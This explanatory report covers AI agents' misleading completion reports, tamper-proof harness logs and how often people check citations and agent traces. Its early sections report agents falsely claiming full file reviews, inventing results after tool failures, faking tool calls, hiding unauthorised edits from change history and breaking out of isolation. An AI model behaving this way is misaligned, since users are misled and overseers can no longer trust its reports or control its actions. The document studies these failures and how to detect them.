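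Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when agents review files. They gave 12 models tasks such as checking a billing service for security faults or vetting mathematical proofs. The tools worked, and the files were short enough for each model to read in full. The test was lenient, since an agent got credit for reading a file if it saw a single line found nowhere else. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent).

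A second model then compared each agent's report with the list of unread files. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review. In 213 it did not mention that it had left files unread, and in 152 it admitted this. The reports were therefore misleading in 80.4 per cent of incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

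These rates do not apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions from everyday use, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, but this figure does not show what share of sessions contained an inaccurate report.

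Some false reports start when a tool fails. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) distinguishes false success, such as "the tests pass" after the test program has crashed, from fabricated detail, such as a description of an attachment that never arrived. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a failure honestly when the software flagged it, and invented values mostly when they had to detect the failure themselves. Clearer error messages might prevent many of these reports, but they would not help with the file reviews, where no tool had failed.

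The harness can also turn a model's guess into a false report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models had made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a command and a final answer in the same text. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the command. The user then received the result the model expected, as if the tool had returned it.

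Training may encourage the habit. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims complete work to one that admits a gap. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its 2025 model o3, and tried to correct them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Reports from the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of incomplete reviews.

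Developers now treat agents' false claims of success as defects. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it delegates work to) without verifying them.

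### Why a recorded log is safer

Smyth and colleagues could catch the false reports because they had a log that the models did not write. The harness adds an entry to this log when it carries out a command, so a file the agent never opened has no entry. The model writes the final report itself and can claim "I checked all the files" whether or not it opened any of them.

The log is only safe if the agent cannot alter it, so developers need to store it where the agent has no permission to write. *The Agent Knew* notes that earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorised edits from a project's change history. Smyth and colleagues describe a more extensive case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and the evaluation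 group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined.

Even a secure log cannot show whether an agent's stated reason drove its answer. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that such a log also often does not show which source supports which claim.

### What a user can infer from an unverified display

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, most links worked and led to relevant pages even when support was missing. Support for one claim is also little evidence about the rest of the answer. In Oumi's data, about 94 per cent of supported claims came from overviews that answered the question correctly, but so did about 88 per cent of unsupported claims. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported a health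 overview and how accurate and complete it was (ρ = 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

The evidence is better for individual claims. Amani and colleagues rated claims from ChatGPT for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. Claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, while claims that no retrieved page supported averaged 2.84. A user with time for one check should therefore check the claim they intend to act on, and should not judge the whole answer by the result. A missing citation doesn't show that a claim is false, because the agent may have read good evidence and failed to cite it.

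An agent's claim that it finished the work deserves particular caution. In the file reviews, 366 runs opened every file and 409 falsely claimed to have done so. Even if all 366 had also claimed to be complete, only 47 per cent of those claims would have been true. An admission that some files remain unread is more useful, because it lets the user know that work remains. The agents that admitted this missed 76.8 per cent of the planted defects.

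If the interface shows a log that the harness wrote and the agent could not edit, the user can rely on it to tell whether a command ran. A missing entry for the second booking site is strong evidence that the agent never opened it. An entry for a click is weaker evidence that the click had its intended effect, as the wrong date in the fare search shows.

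## How often people open sources and logs, and what checking costs

An accurate record helps catch errors only if someone compares it with the result. Most people never open everyday citations. Skipping the check is often reasonable, because checking takes time and many answers matter little, but not in every case.

### Clicks in browsing records

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track it. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

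Pew inferred these clicks by running each search again in April, collecting the links on the page and comparing them with the next address the person had visited. It kept only the first three sources in each summary, so a click on a fourth would look like a visit to an unrelated site. Some summaries may also have changed before Pew repeated the searches. But even if Pew missed half of the clicks, the true rate would be only 2 per cent.

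Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, covering 91,121 visits to Google's results pages, in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After accounting for differences between people and between types of query, they still found fewer clicks on search results when a summary appeared. They could not show that the summaries caused this.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used a larger data set of US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4 per cent of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4 per cent of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site.

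The 5.4 per cent figure includes many sessions that offered no citations, so it does not measure how often people open the citations they can see. Only about 1.3 per cent of ChatGPT answers contained a citation in June 2025, and 6.8 per cent in May 2026, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb reported by Search Engine Journal. The click rate was 13.6 per cent when the household was mostly visiting sites for software developers around the time of the session, and 12.9 per cent when it was mostly visiting academic sites.

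People report far more clicking than these records show. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 9 per cent of survey respondents across 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents, or roughly four in ten of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the source. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey for publishers in which 34 per cent said they would click at least one media link on a Google page with an AI summary. The surveys asked about news and the browsing records cover all topics, but the gap is too large for a developer to rely on users' own estimates.

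### Clicks when accuracy is the task

Ouyang and Narechania studied the references that chatbots give and how people use them. They asked nine systems 30 questions each and collected 1,517 references from the 270 answers. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48 points out of 20, and Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest average, 11.65. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, while DeepSeek gave 2.1.

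They then asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The instructions did not mention references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22 per cent and 12 per cent. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with Qwen, whose references had the lowest accuracy score.

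Twelve students are too few to establish a rate, but there are good reasons why theirs was higher than Pew's. They knew they were in a study, and the researchers had asked them to judge accuracy, which someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to do. A wrong answer about autumn leaves would not have harmed them, though. Browsing records show how much people use a display in practice, because they include every trivial question, while task-based studies come closer to showing what people do when they have a reason to care.

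The difference matters for the net-benefit condition. In the earlier example, users without a display caught 30 per cent of errors and users who inspected one caught 80 per cent. If 12 per cent of users inspect the display, it still breaks even when reassurance lowers the others' catch rate by nearly seven percentage points. At Pew's rate of 1 per cent, a drop of half a point cancels the benefit.

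### Why a click is not an inspection

People often click for reasons other than checking. Among chatbot users in the Reuters Institute survey who clicked through to news sources, 51 per cent said they wanted more detail. Some clicked to verify the story, and chatbot users were more likely to give this reason than users of search engines or social media. Other people click to buy something or use a tool on the site. Even a user who wants to check may leave as soon as the page looks relevant.

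Users can also check a claim without clicking its citation, by hovering over the link to read a preview, searching again in different words or asking a colleague. Pew would have recorded the new search as "continuing to search Google". Click rates therefore probably overstate how often people compare a source with a claim, and they miss the checks people make in other ways.

Wikipedia is a useful comparison because its citations are meant to let readers verify the text. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) recorded readers' interactions with references on the English site for a month in 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29 per cent of page views (0.56 per cent on desktop and 0.13 per cent on mobile) and hovered over a footnote on 1.4 per cent. Of the 24 million cited addresses, 93 per cent received no recorded clicks that month.

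Readers clicked on references more often in short articles than in long ones (0.68 per cent against 0.27 per cent). The researchers compared articles matched on topic, popularity and number of references. When an article grew, its click rate fell. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly use references to find information the article lacks, which is different from checking what it says.

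Low click rates do less harm on Wikipedia than in a chatbot. Thousands of people read the same article, and one who finds an unsupported sentence can remove it for everyone else. Piccardi and colleagues excluded editors, the people most likely to do this, from their data. A chatbot or agent usually writes its answer for one user, so if that user doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

### How often people open a trace

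There is much less evidence on agents' records, and it comes mainly from small studies. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), participants reviewed possible security faults in software, using a tool that explained each one and linked the explanation to the path data took through the program. Twelve of the 16 participants opened explanations of individual steps, 134 times in all, and 11 jumped from a step to the code. Only six opened a longer optional explanation, for a total of 12 times.

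These rates are far higher than those for web citations. But the participants were doing a review, and each step was short and one click from the code it described. They were also following a path through a program, which is more orderly than a full log of an agent's actions. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations* suggests that the short version was usually enough, but the counts cannot show whether people who skipped the longer one missed anything.

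In ordinary work, people seem to check only part of an agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers said they used spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as the task went on.

Agents often produce too much material for anyone to review in full. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) measured the logs of coding agents, and those of one agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 144,587 lines and more than 10 million characters. At six characters a word and 250 words a minute, reading one log would take about 110 hours. In a study of *Atlas* (2026), an interface for reviewing research agents, the 28 runs lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 170 items each, many of them retrieved papers.

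### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a user should check a result depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the result is wrong, s the chance that checking reveals the error, L the loss that the user avoids by catching it, and c the cost of the check. A user who doesn't check expects to lose p·L. A user who does check pays c but still misses some errors, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − s)L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

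p·s·L > c

Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's results are wrong, a check reveals half the errors, and an error costs the user $20. A check is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $20, or 50 cents. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, that justifies spending up to one minute on it. If an error costs $500, the check is worth $12.50, which justifies up to 25 minutes.

The condition assumes that checking never leads a user to reject a right result. If users wrongly reject a share f of right results, with a loss of G each time, the benefit of checking must also cover an expected loss of (1 − p)·f·G. This extra term can matter a lot when errors are rare, because almost every result is then right and could be wrongly rejected.

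The value of s depends partly on the record. If a user reads only a summary that repeats the agent's mistake, s is close to zero and even a ten-second check is a waste of time. A user who ignores a display because it rarely reveals mistakes may therefore be acting sensibly.

Better displays can lower c. In a study of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They took 145 seconds per question with a standard log viewer and 90 seconds with a redesigned one. At $30 an hour, each question costs $1.21 with the standard viewer and $0.75 with the redesigned one. With the same p and s as before, a check that involves one such question pays for itself with the standard viewer if an error would cost more than about $48, and with the redesigned viewer if it would cost more than about $30.

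### Experiments on the cost of checking

People do seem to respond to the effort that checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four possible exits the path from the start of a maze reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time.

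The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Small mazes are easy to solve unaided, so the highlighting saved little work. In the largest ones, following a coloured line was far quicker than searching for the exit.

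Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). People could still find the error, but only by tracing the route themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path, and no different from when people saw only the suggestion. To make errors much easier to spot, the researchers also tested a version where the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

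In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another experiment, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

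These experiments support the cost model, but the mazes made checking unusually reliable. Every wrong path visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who noticed knew the AI had made a mistake. Errors are seldom this clear in an agent's log. People will check more often if a display takes less effort to check, but they will catch more errors only if it also shows the evidence that reveals them.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people accepted AI recommendations by default when they had no incentive to examine them. Bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was most useful improved decisions, but also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks people completed.

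### When not checking is a mistake

Under the cost model, many users who never click are choosing reasonably. If a wrong answer about a film does no harm, no check is worth making. This reasoning holds only if the user bears the loss and has a fair idea of p, and either condition can fail.

Suppose an error costs the user $20 and other people $480. With the earlier values of p and s, one minute of checking is worthwhile for the user, but 25 minutes would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. A user who considers only their own loss will check far too little. This can easily happen at work, where an employee saves time by accepting an agent's report and a customer or colleague bears the loss if it is wrong.

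Court filings with invented citations show both failures. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material. It contained 2,334 cases when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him on 23 November 2026. A separate UK count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

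Looking up a case to see whether it exists is among the cheapest and most reliable checks. If a lookup takes $10 of a lawyer's time, always reveals an invented case, and a false citation costs the lawyer $10,000, then checking saves money on average when more than one citation in 1,000 is invented. The $10,000 figure is realistic. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and ordered the lawyer to pay opposing counsel up to $10,000 in costs. Such orders also make the lawyer bear a loss that had fallen on someone else.

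The database cannot show how common the failure is, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no invented cases. Charlotin thinks the total is relatively small. New cases also fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would mean that p has fallen, not that people check more. An invented case is also easier to catch than a real case that does not support the argument, because catching the real one requires reading the judgment.

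Users can misjudge p in several ways. They don't count errors they never notice, so a user who rarely checks will think an agent is more reliable than it is. The kind of mistake they see also affects their estimate. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate after it failed at something easy than after it failed at something hard. Users could therefore trust an agent too much on difficult requests because it handles simple ones well.

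Underestimating the error rate can greatly reduce checking. If a user believes that 1 per cent of results are wrong when the true figure is 5 per cent, the risk of a $500 error will seem to justify five minutes of checking instead of 25. Users may not be able to estimate the error rate of AI search summaries well, since even the audits disagree widely.

### Why people miss rare errors

In the model so far, s is fixed, but people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

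*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes miss rates that rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent solely because targets are rarer. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern, so professional training offers little protection.

Searchers appear to miss rare targets mainly because they want more evidence before they report one (a change in criterion), while their ability to tell a target from a harmless object (d′) stays the same. They may also stop looking sooner. For someone reviewing an agent's work, the equivalent would be a growing readiness to say "correct". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) emphasise a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets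 that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements of each image usually reduced both misses and false alarms. In one study with 10 per cent prevalence, however, adding judgements increased the miss rate, because a majority vote produces more misses than individual judgements when most individuals miss the target.

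The effect may be weaker when people check an agent than when they search a scan, partly because feedback seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Users of agents often get no such feedback. But experience or advertising may still lead them to expect few errors, and expectations about how common targets are appear to cause much of the effect.

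Automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely as it proves reliable, also reduces checking. In the survey Reeves describes, about a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode monthly finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40 per cent of daily users. Reeves attributes this to complacency, though people who are satisfied with AI answers may simply use them more. The danger is clearer when the system fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study of scan reading in which inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

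*The Institutional Window* also models how reliable automation can erode the skill needed to check it. In the model, people learn when they work on a case that the AI gets wrong, and forget when they leave the work to the AI. Let h be the share of cases in which they stay engaged, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting. Skill holds steady when φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives

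h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As failures become rarer, h approaches 1. With invented values of 2 for φ and 0.1 for γ, an AI that fails 5 per cent of the time requires people to stay engaged in half of all cases, and one that fails 0.5 per cent of the time requires it in 91 per cent. If people also learn from checking correct results, the required share is lower, but it still rises as the AI improves unless those checks teach as much as failures do.

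The incentive to check also weakens as errors become rarer. Suppose a share p of results are wrong, and a check costs c and catches a share s of the errors. A reviewer who earns a bonus B for catching an error has reason to check only if p·s·B is greater than c, so the bonus must exceed c/(p·s). If a check costs 50 cents and catches half of the errors, the bonus must exceed $20 when 5 per cent of results are wrong and $200 when 0.5 per cent are. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of keeping people engaged grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

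Users can miss a larger share of a better agent's errors and still be better off. If the share of wrong results falls from 20 to 2 per cent and, as a result, users miss 40 per cent of errors instead of 20, the share of all results that are wrong and go unnoticed falls from 4 to 0.8 per cent.

| | Earlier agent | Better agent | Better agent, ten times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
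| Wrong results | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 16 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 0.8 | 8 |

For the same amount of work, the number of missed errors falls from 4 to 0.8. The gain comes entirely from the agent, as users catch 1.2 errors instead of 16. If people respond to the better agent by giving it ten times as much work, they miss twice as many errors as before. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar point about a public agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications.

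## What citations do to trust and to accuracy

Most people never open a citation, so much of its effect must come from simply seeing it. In experiments, citations make people trust an answer a little more, and bad links seem to raise trust about as much as good ones. This added trust doesn't necessarily make people worse at spotting errors. When researchers at Princeton University and Microsoft measured accuracy as well as confidence, links to real sources raised both.

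### Random citations

Ding and colleagues built a question-answering website to test whether citations raise trust even if nobody checks them. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the user hovered over it.

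For valid citations, the researchers ran a Google search on the finished answer and used the top results. These pages could support the answer, but ChatGPT had not taken the answer from them. For random citations, the researchers used web addresses from other participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 on a ten-point scale without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, trust was 0.39 points higher with valid citations than with none, but only 0.13 points higher with random ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a 0.13-point difference is weak support for this.

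The random citations also seem unlikely to have lowered trust by 0.27 points, because they looked exactly like valid ones until the user hovered, and participants hovered on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 per cent). If hovering caused the whole difference, it would have had to lower the rating of each checked answer by about 2.7 points. Yet the random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Checking a random citation didn't lower trust in later answers either. Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw valid ones. The regression overstates the certainty of such differences because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

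When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than if it had no citation. Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the reassurance of a citation, or people may have hovered because they already doubted the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so some of the extra trust in cited answers may have been deserved.

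### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, report a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine searches, on subjects from gun control to vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. The rest saw other designs, such as highlighting on doubtful passages.

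Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed, on seven-point scales. The researchers averaged the five ratings, with bias reversed, to measure trust. They also asked how willing people were to share the answer with a friend. Links raised trust by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and willingness to share by 0.121 points. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the group assignments in the data, differences this large appeared 3.0 per cent of the time for trust and 4.4 per cent for sharing. The effects are probably real, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the size of the sample.

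To test the effect of bad links, Li and Aral replaced one link in the answers to seven of the searches. In five answers the new link was broken, and in two it opened an irrelevant page. Each participant in the links group saw three of the seven answers with a bad link. Trust was 0.021 points lower for these answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Willingness to share barely changed. The researchers conclude that links create trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken".

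The text and the other links stayed the same, so someone who trusted the altered answer just as much was not necessarily wrong about its accuracy. Readers also couldn't tell that a link was broken unless they tried it. People with links made about 0.33 more clicks per page than people without them, which is about one link for every three answers even if every extra click went to a link. The result therefore shows that people seldom notice bad links, but it is little evidence of how they react when they find one.

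One of Google's original answers comes closer to testing misplaced trust. The answer, to a question about government policies to fight inflation, included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links raised trust in this answer but made no detectable difference to trust in another faulty answer, which gave the wrong age range for a vaccine booster.

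### Why a link reassures people

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two answers they trusted, then added an explanation to the same answers and asked again. Citing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. People's trust also did not always match the quality of the answers.

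*Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, suggests that chatbot users take the presence of linked sources as an assurance of accuracy. They tended to check an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. Such a user would probably miss a plausible error, such as a realistic fare for the wrong day.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel a need to check them. When people did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, which can reveal a misquotation but not an error in the source.

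### When the answer is wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether people accept more wrong answers when they see citations, which the evidence above doesn't show. Each of 308 people answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one (a 2×2×2 design).

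The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including persuasive ones for wrong answers. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant, mostly accurate pages, so a page cited for a wrong answer could well contradict it.

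The first three rows and the last row of the table come from Kim and colleagues. The others follow from their figures, using the definitions of d′ and the criterion given earlier.

| | Neither | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| User accuracy when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
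| User accuracy overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Criterion | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When an answer had no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 percentage points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points. Explanations raised acceptance of both, as the reassurance hypothesis predicts. They made people more inclined to judge any answer correct (a shift in the criterion) and only slightly better at telling right from wrong (d′).

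Without links, d′ is negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. They did so because the questions were difficult and the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Even with links, people accepted more than two-thirds of wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was little better than chance.

Most chatbots explain their answers by default, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus links. When Theta was wrong, adding links to an explanation raised people's accuracy from 17.2 to 23.1 per cent, a smaller gain than links gave without an explanation. People were also slightly less likely to click a link when there was an explanation (25.0 per cent against 28.2 when Theta was right), though this difference could be due to chance.

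Links alone were best for catching errors, but they would not always give the highest overall accuracy. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, accuracy would have been 69 per cent with links alone and 74 per cent with links and an explanation. By the same calculation, adding the explanation raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time.

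Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could catch the error without opening a source. One included the claim that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's population, followed by figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 30.3 per cent of the time even with the contradictory explanations, and 16.7 per cent of the time with the consistent ones.

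### What clicking contributed

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. Participants opened links for 154 (25 per cent) of the 616 wrong answers that had them. They were right in 37.0 per cent of those cases, compared with 24.2 per cent when they did not open any and 19.5 per cent when the wrong answer had no links.

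In the net-benefit condition, this gives q = 0.25, a = 37.0 per cent, b = 24.2 per cent and n = 19.5 per cent:

0.25 × 37.0 + 0.75 × 24.2 = 27.4 per cent, which is greater than 19.5

With links, people caught about eight more wrong answers in every hundred. Kim and colleagues assigned the links at random, so this is good evidence that the links helped. The difference between 37.0 and 24.2 per cent is weaker evidence about the effect of clicking, because people who clicked may already have been more careful or suspicious.

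For instance, suppose that without links, people would have been right 30 per cent of the time in the cases where they clicked and 16 per cent of the time in the others. The average would still be 19.5 per cent. Clicking would then have raised accuracy by 7 points, from 30 to 37 per cent, even though the simple difference between cases where people clicked links and cases where they left them unclicked is nearly 13 points. People were also more accurate after clicking when Theta was right (81.7 against 74.8 per cent), which could be because the sources helped or because more careful users clicked.

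The reassurance hypothesis predicts that people are less accurate with links they don't click than with no links. Accuracy was instead higher with unclicked links, at 24.2 per cent compared with 19.5 per cent without links, though the difference of 4.7 points could be chance. Self-selection could still hide some reassurance, but the figures limit how much. People clicked in a quarter of cases. If accuracy in those cases would have been zero without links, the lowest possible, accuracy in the rest would have been 19.5 ÷ 0.75, or 26.0 per cent. Reassurance can therefore have lowered accuracy in the unclicked cases by at most 1.8 points, before allowing for sampling error.

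This limit may not hold elsewhere. The questions were so hard that people caught few errors even without links, so adding links could not reduce that number by much. Someone who knows train fares well might catch half of an agent's errors unaided, and a reassuring link could then lead them to miss many more. Participants in the experiment could also open the links but not run their own searches, which is a common way to catch errors.

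The gain may also be smaller in everyday use because people click less. If links help only the people who click them, a click rate of 25 per cent and an accuracy of 37.0 per cent after a click would mean that people catch 4.4 more wrong answers in every hundred. At the 1 per cent click rate that Pew found for Google's summaries, they would catch about 0.2 more.

### How trust and accuracy can both rise

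These experiments are more consistent with each other than their headline results suggest. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43, but fewer people accepted the wrong answer. If Kim and colleagues had measured only confidence, they could have concluded that links only reassured people. Some of the extra confidence probably came from people who had found the error, but most people still accepted the wrong answer.

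Participants also used a seven-point scale to rate how well Theta justified each answer, a measure closer to the trust ratings in the other experiments. When answers came without explanations, links raised the rating from 2.58 to 4.45 for right answers and from 2.81 to 3.90 for wrong ones. So links made even wrong answers look better justified, but the effect was larger for right answers. An average across all answers would have shown the rise in trust but not the improvement in judgment.

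The quality of the sources also matters because it determines what a person finds after clicking. A real page about Brazil's population can show that Theta is wrong, while a broken link shows only that the citation is faulty. Audits of real products find that citations often open a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. A reader who skims such a page may become more confident in a wrong answer. Good and bad links that look alike should have the same effect on people who never click.

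The most worrying combination is a wrong answer with a convincing link to a useless page. Kim and colleagues did not test bad links. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral found that bad links can raise trust, but they did not measure how often people accepted wrong answers, so these studies do not show how many more errors people would accept because of bad links.

People may also distrust an answer because it lacks links. Twenty-nine of Theta's users wrote that they had rejected its answer when it gave no sources, and one called missing links a "red flag". Each of them saw answers with and without links, which made the contrast obvious. Ding and colleagues gave each person the same number of citations throughout, so people who saw none had no cited answers for comparison. As citations become routine, users may grow suspicious of an answer without them, even if it is correct.

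### When people do look at the source

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined what happens once people open the evidence. They had 162 people check details that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer. The researchers excluded responses from people who had not opened the evidence, so the experiment measures the value of inspecting evidence but not how often people do it.

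People given the whole article were right 85.7 per cent of the time and people given passages 83.1 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The passages cut the average time for a correct judgment from 45.8 to 33.0 seconds. The reported rates imply that people accepted roughly 26 per cent of wrong answers with the article and 19 per cent with passages. People with passages also rejected more right answers, about 16 per cent compared with 9 per cent for people with the article. People given the AI's explanation accepted roughly 60 per cent of wrong answers and trusted the original AI more.

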